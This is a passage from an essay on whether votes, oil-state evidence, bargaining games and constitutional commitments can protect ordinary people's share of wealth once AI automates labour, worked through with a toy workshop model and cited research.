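A vote is worth more in some decisions than in others. Aumann and colleagues compare citizens with noncitizens, who own the same amount but cannot vote. If a majority can redistribute income and utility rises in proportion to it, a citizen ends up with three times as much as a noncitizen. That ratio fits the rule of keeping half and sharing the rest. If the two groups are the same size and each person starts with one unit, everyone keeps 0.5 and the citizens alone share the rest, so each citizen ends up with 1.5.

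They reach a very different result for public goods, such as libraries and television programmes that nobody can be prevented from using. They prove that in a large population, who has the vote does not affect which public goods the society chooses.

Their example has equal numbers of book lovers and television fans, with the same resources, but only the television fans can vote. The society still divides its resources equally between books and television, because the book lovers can buy votes and need those of only slightly more than half the fans. If there are 100 million fans, one vote changes the amount of television by about one part in 100 million, so a fan loses almost nothing by selling it. The fans therefore underbid one another until a vote costs next to nothing.

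Redistribution is different because a voter on the losing side may lose money. However, Aumann and colleagues add in a footnote that their theorem also covers redistribution if there are only a few possible schemes, such as a flat tax that funds an equal payment to everyone. A worker would receive that payment however they voted, so they would have little reason to hold out for a good price for their vote.

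This result is a problem for anyone who expects votes to secure a universal income after automation. But it probably understates what votes can do in practice, because a secret ballot prevents vote buyers from checking how people voted. Campaign spending and lobbying only partly get around this obstacle.

### When wealth is the vote

Rich people may also have more influence than their single vote gives them. Osborne models this by giving wealthier people more voting weight. In the cases he works out, if influence rises less than proportionally with wealth, richer people pay a larger fraction of their wealth in tax. If it rises more than proportionally, poor people pay taxes and rich people receive subsidies. If influence rises in proportion to wealth, and utility in proportion to money, voting redistributes nothing because everyone gets back what they paid into the pool.

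Jordan (2003), in *Majority rule with dollar voting*, studies a game in which wealth is the only source of power. Any group with more than half of the total wealth can take all the rest. The core contains only divisions in which one person owns everything or two people own half each.

In the workshop, the owner starts with 98% of the wealth and can take the gardens too, which gives (102, 0, 0). An equal division of 34 each would not last either. Any two people would hold two thirds of the wealth, so they could rob the third and end up with 51 each. Neither could then rob the other, because neither would have more than half.

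Jordan finds more stable divisions that leave ordinary people a share when he uses a weaker definition of stability. He uses John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's stable set, a collection of divisions in which none upsets another and at least one upsets any division outside it. The stable set here includes every division in which one person has exactly half, and equal divisions among two, four, eight or any other power of two.

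With four equal owners, for instance, three could rob the fourth, but each would then hold a third of the wealth, and any two could rob the remaining one. Each of the three has reason to fear being the next one robbed. In the workshop, the split (51, 25.5, 25.5) survives for a similar reason. A worker who helped the owner rob the other worker would face an owner with more than half of the wealth, who could then take everything.

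Jordan calls this a balance of power, but it would be fragile in a growing economy. If the owner's wealth grew even slightly faster than the workers', it would soon pass half of the total, and the workers would lose their protection.

In Jordan and Obadia's *Stable sets in majority pillage games*, by contrast, the larger group wins and wealth only breaks ties. The two workers together could then always take from the owner. But people who are not directly affected don't count towards either side, so the owner could use greater wealth to rob one worker while the other stood by.

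### Governments that no longer need their people

A vote to tax the owner matters only if someone will collect the tax. Whether the workshop works like Kurz and Aumann's democracy or like Jordan's game depends on whom the police and army obey, and on why the government listens to voters at all.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that elections are only part of the reason governments have served their people. Governments also needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. That need gave rulers a reason to build schools and extend political rights, including the vote, which is harder to take back than a promise. AI could remove the need in three areas.

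- Taxes. A government that lives on its citizens' earnings gains when they are healthy and well educated. If most of its revenue came from AI companies, it would gain much less.
- Security forces. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, and a ruler who mistreats the population also mistreats their families. Autonomous weapons would not refuse, and AI surveillance could help a government stop a protest before it began.
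- Law. People now write, interpret and enforce the rules. If AI systems did most of this work, the law could become too complicated for citizens to challenge.

Elections could continue, but Kulveit and colleagues expect them to matter less as politicians rely on AI for advice and it becomes easier for governments to withdraw people's rights. They think this could happen without anyone planning it, as each government adopts AI to save money or keep up with its rivals.

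Other writers call the danger an "intelligence curse". The name comes from the "resource curse", the theory that oil and minerals harm the countries that have them. On this view, governments and companies look after people who bring in money or who could remove them from power. A government that got its revenue from AI would have little reason to pay for schools or benefits unless voters or rebels could still threaten it.

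The treatment of retired people seems to count against this. They no longer work or serve in the army, yet rich democracies pay them generous pensions, partly because they vote. But these governments also need the pensioners' working children, who expect to grow old themselves. The example shows that when most adults work, votes can protect those who don't.

In the workshop, the workers' 17.5 depends on the threat of a tax that somebody would enforce. If the owner's machines did the policing and obeyed only the owner, the workers would fall back to 1 each, or to nothing if the owner took the gardens. They would also lose their power to wreck the machine. Losing human security forces therefore seems more dangerous to the workers than the government losing interest in their earnings. A government that gained nothing from its people's earnings might still have to listen to them if it depended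 on human soldiers.

### Countries that live on oil

Governments funded by oil offer the closest real test. They can operate without taxing ordinary people much, and many of them are dictatorships, though they might have been dictatorships even without oil.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to rule this out by comparing each country with itself over time, using data that go back to 1800. According to Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, Haber and Menaldo examined 53 countries that relied on natural resources. Higher resource income seemed to go with less democracy in 8 of them and more democracy in 19, with no clear pattern in the other 26. Haber and Menaldo's statistical tests, some covering 163 countries, also found no resource curse, and several suggested that resource income favours democracy.

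Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion for recent decades. They point out that no country produced economically significant amounts of oil before 1918, and that foreign companies took much of the profit until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry or renegotiated their contracts. According to one study they cite, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. The theory is about governments that live on oil revenue, so it could hardly apply before they received that revenue.

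They also object that comparing oil countries only with their own past leaves out a control group. Oil countries became more democratic after the 1970s, but other countries did so much faster.

| Period | How often countries became democracies |
|---|---|
| 1940 to 1980 | Almost the same rate with and without oil |
| After 1980, counting countries with at least $100 of oil income per person | More than twice as often without oil |
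| After 1980, counting only those with at least $500 per person | Five times as often without oil |

The size of the effect depends on when it is assumed to have begun. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's score on a democracy scale from 0 to 100 by 1 point over five years, assuming the effect began in 1980, or by 4.7 points, assuming it began in 1984. Andersen and Ross estimate that oil explains only about 3% of the variation in oil producers' scores after 1984. They chose a turning point around 1980 after seeing the data, but their result holds for a range of nearby years, and the nationalisations are an independent reason to expect a change around then.

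Their criticism of Haber and Menaldo is convincing. Oil money has probably helped dictators stay in power since about 1980, but it is far from determining a country's politics by itself.

The countries now building the most powerful AI include established democracies, and for them the evidence is more encouraging. Andersen and Ross cite studies finding that oil keeps dictatorships from becoming democracies but has no average effect on existing democracies. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* lists Norway, Canada and Denmark as major producers that are stable democracies. It also reports Thad Dunning's finding that oil-rich countries in Latin America have been more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that dictatorships there were more likely to become democracies if they had oil.

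Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had honest officials, working courts and a free press long before it found oil. It put the proceeds in a public fund now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. This suggests that it is best to build strong institutions before the money arrives.

Dictatorships with similar oil wealth can also treat their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog explain such differences by how much rulers fear being overthrown. If they are right, resistance can protect people whose work the ruler doesn't need, as long as the ruler believes it might succeed.

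### How far the comparison with oil goes

Oil has never made a population as unnecessary as full automation might. Norway gets only about 30% of its public revenue from oil, so its government still needs people to work and pay taxes. Even the richest oil monarchies need human police, soldiers and officials. Norway's success is therefore good evidence that a democracy can manage a huge windfall, but much weaker evidence that a democracy could survive if the state no longer needed its citizens' work or taxes.

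Oil also runs out, so rulers who depend on it have a reason to educate people for other work, while rulers who depend on AI do not. But a government that owns its oil wells faces no rival at home, whereas private companies own most of the leading AI systems. Politicians might want voters' support in a struggle with those companies, which would give voters some bargaining power unless the politicians and the companies joined forces.

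Governments have already limited what a leading AI company can do. In 2022, the US Commerce Department stopped Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, from selling its A100 and H100 chips to China without a licence. Nvidia complied but designed weaker versions, the A800 and H800, for Chinese customers. In 2023, the department restricted those too.

So Jordan's game does not yet describe the United States, since a very valuable company could not do as it liked. But the case is evidence of the state's power over companies that supply compute, and it shows very little about whether citizens can control the state. Officials wrote the new rules under an existing export-control law, without a new vote. If citizens lost control of their government, officials could use the same power over AI companies for their own ends.

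### What evidence would settle it

Osborne notes in his thesis that economists can observe what people buy and sell, but not threats that nobody needs to carry out. An owner who pays a tax might fear the voters, be generous, or still need workers. We can learn more in cases where these motives would lead to different behaviour.

One test would be to track public spending as governments come to rely less on taxing wages and more on taxing the profits of AI companies. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, spending on schools, health and benefits should fall relative to what those governments can afford, even where elections remain free. If votes are enough, it should hold steady or rise. Andersen and Ross's work suggests comparing these countries with others where the shift is slower, and waiting several years for the results. Their estimated effect of oil was almost five times as large over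 five years as over one.

Another test is whether a majority can pass a large tax on AI owners against their opposition, collect it and keep it through several elections. A tax that the owners support would be weaker evidence that votes still count. The strongest evidence would come from a country where most of the people who benefit from the tax had already lost their jobs, because the owners could no longer be paying it to keep their workforce healthy or content.

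The pessimists' case also depends on whether people still staff the police and the army. Suppose two democracies relied equally on AI for revenue, but only one had automated its security forces. If citizens lost influence in both, the loss of tax revenue from workers would be enough to explain it. If they lost influence only in the country with automated forces, keeping people in those jobs would protect the influence of everyone else's vote, even if machines could do the work more cheaply.

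## Can a bargain made now bind people who later need no one?

A democracy that keeps people in its police and army would have to go on doing so after machines could do the work for less. Workers face the same difficulty with anything they win today. While companies are still building AI, people can trade their labour and votes for lasting guarantees, but those guarantees would matter most once the people who gave them no longer needed anything in return.

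### The workshop over two periods

Suppose the workshop runs for two periods. In the first, the owner and the two workers make 10 the old way, and they can also build an AI without losing any output. If they build it, they make 102 in the second period, counting the gardens. If they don't, they make 10 again. Building the AI raises the total over both periods from 20 to 112.

How much each worker can claim depends on whose help the owner needs. If building takes both workers, the owner and one worker can make only 6 in each period on their own, or 12 in total. The other worker can therefore get up to 112 − 12 = 100 in the core, and an equal split of about 37 each is stable. If one worker is enough, the owner and that worker can make 6 in the first period and 101 in the second, or 107 in total, so the other worker can get no more than 112 − 107 = 5.

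| Who can build the AI | One worker's total in the core | Both workers' total if they act as one |
|---|---|---|
| Only the owner and both workers | 2 to 100 | 4 to 112 |
| The owner and either worker | 2 to 5 | 4 to 112 |
| The owner alone | 2 to 5 | 4 to 12 |

If the owner needs only one of the two workers to build the AI, forming a union raises the most the workers can get in total from 10 to 112, and an equal split becomes stable again. If the owner can build the AI alone, a union can get at most 12, which is the first period's output of 10 plus the 2 that the gardens yield in the second.

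Few people today are in as strong a position as the workers in the top row. An AI company needs engineers, chip makers and electricians, but it could manage without any one of them, and most people's jobs contribute little to building AI. But most people can withhold permission, for example by voting for politicians who would refuse to approve a data centre or its power lines.

### When nothing enforces the promise

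These figures assume that everyone keeps the agreement. Suppose building the machine takes both workers, and the owner promises each of them 34 in the second period. By then the machine exists, and the only division in the core is (100, 1, 1). The owner can keep the 100 and leave. If nothing enforces the agreement, the owner will break any promise of more than 1 each.

Workers who foresee this will want their money in advance, but there is only 10 to pay them with. Even if the owner gives up all of it, each worker gets 5 now and 1 later, for a total of 6. If workers each earn 4 per period in the old economy, they will refuse to build, because refusing gets them 8 over two periods. The three people then make 20 instead of 112, and the owner gets 4 instead of 37, so the owner would gain a lot from being able to make an unbreakable promise.

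The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in its background paper for that year's economics prize, gives this kind of commitment problem as a reason inefficient institutions persist. The problem can also lead the powerful to reform. According to *Why do elites extend property rights* (2024), elites may protect other people's property because people invest less when they fear losing it. The workshop's owner has a similar reason to offer guarantees, but only until the workers have built the machine.

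It also depends on both workers being needed. If either one is enough, a worker who holds out may be left with only a garden, worth 2 over the two periods. Each may then agree to help on poor terms for fear that the other will do so first.

### Cores over time

The ordinary core treats an agreement as something people carry out all at once. Game theorists have also studied agreements that take time, in which a group may change its mind partway through. Gale discussed a sequential version of the core in 1978, and Repullo and Koutsougeras later discussed others. Predtechenski, Herings and Peters (2001), in *The Strong Sequential Core for Two-period Economies*, require a division under which no group can do better by leaving, whether at the start or later, when everyone knows how events have turned out and holds whatever earlier contracts have delivered.

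In the workshop, if building takes both workers and nobody has signed a contract that will be honoured, the second test cuts the most a worker can get from 100 to 10. That worker would get 9 from the first period's output and 1 from the garden in the second period.

Contracts can help in a less obvious way than by handing over the final shares. Predtechenski and colleagues give an example, presented here with round numbers. Ann will have 9 loaves and 9 bottles of wine if it rains, and Ben will have 1 of each. If it stays dry, their positions will be reversed. They would like to agree on 5 of each whatever happens, but whoever ends up rich will refuse to share.

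Suppose they sign a contract under which the rich one hands over 8 loaves. If it rains, Ann then has 1 loaf and 9 bottles, while Ben has 9 loaves and 1 bottle. Both want to trade until each has 5 loaves and 5 bottles. The contract covers only bread, but it leaves each of them with something the other needs, so self-interest leads them to an equal split of both goods.

The same idea would work in the automated workshop. Suppose the owner keeps the chips but each worker owns half of the power supply, and the AI needs all of it. The owner can then make nothing alone, and an equal split of the 102 is stable. The protection weakens as alternatives become cheaper. If the owner could buy another power supply for 20, they could net 80 alone, and the workers could get no more than 22 between them.

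Predtechenski and colleagues prove that if people can trade every future good in advance, for every way events might turn out, the second test rules out nothing. But when there is only one good, and the possible futures outnumber the available contracts by at least two, almost no economy has a division that passes both tests. Nobody today could write a contract for every way AI might develop. The model also assumes that contracts are carried out, so somebody would still have to make Ann hand over the bread.

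### Why elites gave people the vote

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, use the commitment problem to explain why European elites gave poor people the vote, even though this would mean higher taxes. In their model, the poor can threaten a revolution only in some years. The elite could buy them off in those years, but it would stop paying when the danger passed. The vote lets the poor set taxes even in years when they can't threaten a revolution.

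Suppose a transfer is worth 1 a year to a poor person, and that person values a payment 10% less for each year it is delayed. A permanent transfer is then worth 10. If an elite pays only when threatened, its promise is worth less than 10, and how much less depends on how often the threat returns.

| How often the threat returns | Value of the elite's promise | Value of a vote that nobody can take back |
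|---|---|---|
| Every year | 10 | 10 |
| 8 years in 10 | 8.2 | 10 |
| 1 year in 10 | 1.9 | 10 |
| Never | 1 | 10 |

If a revolution were worth 5 to the poor, the elite's promises would prevent it only if the threat returned in at least 44% of years. If the threat returned less often, the elite would have to give the poor the vote. So, in this model, the poor are less likely to get the vote when they are better organised, because their strength makes the elite's promises believable. Acemoglu and Robinson think this fits Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party and built a welfare state long before it became a full democracy in 1919.

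An elite might also keep paying in quiet years to preserve its reputation. Acemoglu and Robinson show that this makes promises credible in more cases, but not when threats are too rare, because the elite then loses too little by breaking a promise. They later corrected their formal result on when elites grant the vote, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) comments on the correction. The correction doesn't affect the values in the table, which follow from the payments alone.

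The bottom row describes workers who have become harmless as well as unnecessary. The owner pays them once, while they can still cause trouble, and then stops. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) applies the theory to AI in this way. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Carvalho expects elites to lose both their need for workers and their fear of unrest, and he suggests that virtual worlds could distract people from politics. He presents this as an extreme risk, not the most likely outcome.

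A vote is worth 10 in the table only because the model assumes that nobody can take the vote away. France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, but restrictions removed 2.8 million men from the rolls in 1850, and a coup followed in 1851. Acemoglu and Robinson, in *Theory of Political Transitions*, note that soldiers in Latin America often staged coups to reduce redistribution. They argue that excluding voters becomes harder once political parties have formed. It may become easier if the excluded can neither strike nor fight.

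### How well the theory fits the history

Acemoglu and Robinson's strongest evidence is the timing of reform in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. Enlightenment ideas had spread across Europe by the early nineteenth century, yet these countries extended voting rights decades apart, usually after unrest. Redistribution came afterwards. In Britain, which extended the vote in 1867 and 1884, taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, and the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900.

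Later research supports the claim that unrest helped bring about reform. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, mapped 2,818 riots by English farm labourers in 1830 and 1831, and counted those within 10 km of each constituency. In the 1831 election, constituencies with more riots nearby swung further towards politicians who favoured reform. By their lowest estimate, the riots explain about half of the national swing.

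But the labourers who rioted didn't get the vote. The Reform Act of 1832 only raised the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%, and the new voters were people with property. Acemoglu and Robinson write that, in their model, giving votes to a minority has no value as a commitment to the poor. Their theory fits the act of 1867 better, because that act made workers the majority in every urban constituency.

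There is other evidence against treating 1832 as a surrender to the threat of revolt.

- Acemoglu and Robinson quote the prime minister, Earl Grey, as wanting to prevent "the necessity of revolution". Osborne (2017), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, argues from the full speech that Grey meant a sweeping change to the electoral system, such as universal suffrage, and not a rebellion.
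- *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019) examines how members of parliament voted on reform in March 1831. Peaceful campaigning and political advantage both mattered. Violence had some influence if it happened in towns, but not in the countryside.
- Earlier revolts in Britain had united the elite instead of winning concessions, according to *Channeling the "Restless Spirit of Innovation"* (2011).

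Russia offers a more direct test of the commitment argument. *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (Castañeda Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2016) examines the local assemblies that the tsar's government created in its reforms of the 1860s. Peasants got fewer seats in districts where unrest had been more frequent, which is the surprising pattern that Acemoglu and Robinson predict. But later redistribution did not follow the pattern expected if the seats had worked as a commitment.

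The evidence that unrest can win political rights is good, but the evidence that those rights work by binding the powerful in the way the model describes is much weaker. None of these cases shows what happens to such rights once their holders can no longer cause unrest.

### Constitutions and the people who defend them

A constitution could guarantee each worker a share of what AI makes, but someone has to defend it against the owner. *A model of equilibrium institutions* (Guimaraes and Sheedy, 2010) explains why rulers might keep rules they could profit from breaking. In the model, the ruling group promises not to seize people's investments. It could overthrow the rules and take everything, but the group that ruled afterwards would be smaller, so some members would lose their places. Those members defend the rules to protect their own income, even if they care nothing for investors.

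Sharing power among more people therefore makes a promise more believable. It also means sharing the proceeds, and Guimaraes and Sheedy find that rulers share less power than would be best for society. A constitutional guarantee for workers would need judges, officials, soldiers or engineers who would lose their own positions if the owner broke it. The guarantee would fail if the owner could replace them with AI too.

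History gives limited support to the idea that constitutional change can create trust by itself. According to *1689 Uncovering the World New Institutionalism Created*, the economic historian Greg Clark noted that interest rates on English government debt show no break after 1688. Lenders may have felt just as safe before then, although some economists think the political settlement after 1688 made the government's promises credible. Acemoglu and Robinson offer the more modest example that most countries find social security harder to cut than other benefits.

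### Giving people the machine in advance

Giving workers part of the machine in the first period is safer for them than promising them part of its output in the second. If each worker already owns a tenth of the machine, the second-period core is (80, 11, 11), and the owner could get more only by taking the workers' property. Whether the owner could do that depends partly on how compute translates into force.

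*Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) models people who can expel one another by force and can't make binding promises about what happens next. A group with more than half the power can expel everyone else, and its members then share everything in proportion to their power.

Suppose power depends on compute, and three people hold 40, 35 and 25 units. Any two could expel the third, but as in Jordan's game, the weaker of the two refuses to join for fear that the stronger would expel them next, so all three stay. If instead an owner holds 80 units and two workers hold 10 each, the owner can expel both workers without anyone's help. The workers' shares are then safe only if the owner can't ignore the courts.

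Even the balanced arrangement is fragile. If a fourth person arrives with 30 units, the three who hold 25, 30 and 35 can expel the one with 40, and no two of them can then form a stable alliance against the third. Acemoglu and colleagues find that adding or removing one member generally makes a stable group unstable when decisions require only a simple majority of power.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes spreading control much more widely by having the state give each citizen a key to a portion of compute that only they could activate or lease to others. Citizens could then withhold compute much as workers can now withhold labour. The keys would help only if the chips couldn't run without them and the owner couldn't obtain chips without locks. The keys would also have to be in place before the owner stopped needing the citizens' consent.

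### Who can retrain the AI?

An owner who can't be trusted to keep a promise might build an AI that would keep it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself so that going back on it is either impossible or costly. AI agents might serve as commitment devices because they could act on complicated conditions, including some that an ordinary contract would leave open. For example, the workshop's AI could pay each worker a tenth of whatever it makes for as long as it does their work.

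The owner might then retrain the AI to stop paying. Suppose the AI tops up each worker's income to 10. This again costs the owner 18, but now every year, and retraining the AI would cost 50. If the AI will run for only two more years, the remaining payments come to 36, so the owner will keep the bargain. If it will run for ten, they come to 180, and the owner will retrain it immediately. A one-off cost therefore can't protect a permanent payment unless the cost is very large.

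A better safeguard would be to require the workers' consent to any retraining, perhaps by giving each of them part of a key that controls changes to the model. But the owner could leave that model untouched and cheaply run an open-weight model on the same chips instead. The agreement would therefore have to control both what the chips may run and how anyone may change the model.

If a government can order the AI to be retrained, the bargain is only as secure as the citizens' control of that government. If nobody can, the AI will keep its instructions even when they turn out to be mistaken. Growiec and colleagues mention that AI itself could end up administering the gains from growth. An AI that enforced the bargain and that nobody could correct would come close to that.

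*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* also warns that the ability to make credible commitments is "dual-use". Suppose the owner needs both workers to build the AI, and sets up an agent that offers each of them 2.1 over the two periods and refuses any other deal, including their old jobs. The workers can get only 2 each from their gardens, so they accept, and the owner keeps 107.8. A union with a similar agent could do the same to the owner. Making commitments easier may therefore reward whichever side commits first.

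### Early deals and bad terms

Some bargains are possible only while people are uncertain about who will need whom, so waiting can rule them out. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* compares such deals to insurance, which nobody can buy after lightning has struck the house. One of its examples is an agreement to share power that the United States and China would make while neither knows which will lead in AI.

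Suppose two nations are competing for a prize of 100, and each one's utility is the square root of what it gets. If they have equal chances of winning, each would accept 25 for certain instead of gambling, which leaves 50 to bargain over. If one has a 90% chance, it would need at least 81 and its rival at least 1, which leaves 18. Once they know who has won, nothing is left to bargain over, and the winner has no reason to share.

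Making the winner pay is still difficult. Forethought notes that common-law courts typically won't enforce contracts over future income, and suggests that AI could monitor and enforce some agreements. A reader commenting on the article objects that powerful parties have often broken earlier deals. This objection applies to AI enforcement too if the winner controls the AI.

A bargain that did hold could also hurt the workers. Suppose one worker is enough to build the AI, and the three people permanently agree to totals of (107, 2.5, 2.5). This agreement is stable over the two periods. But in Kurz and Aumann's democracy, each worker could expect 17.5 in the second period alone. If the agreement made the workers give up any later claim through politics, they would be much better off without it. They might sign anyway because each feared the other would.

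People may also sign because they misjudge what AI will be worth, and those who can no longer earn a wage would have no way to recover. Forethought proposes requiring people to show they understand a deal, capping how much of their future resources they can stake, and allowing deals to be voided if they were clearly misconceived from the start. Allowing deals to be voided could also weaken the workers' protection, since an owner who regretted a generous bargain would try to have it voided.

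A safer bargain would make a minimum permanent and leave everything above it open to revision. In the workshop, an agreement could give each worker a tenth of the machine permanently and still let them vote for a larger share later. People who had no part in the original bargain would also need a way to claim the minimum. They include children and the citizens of countries whose labour and consent nobody needed to build the AI.
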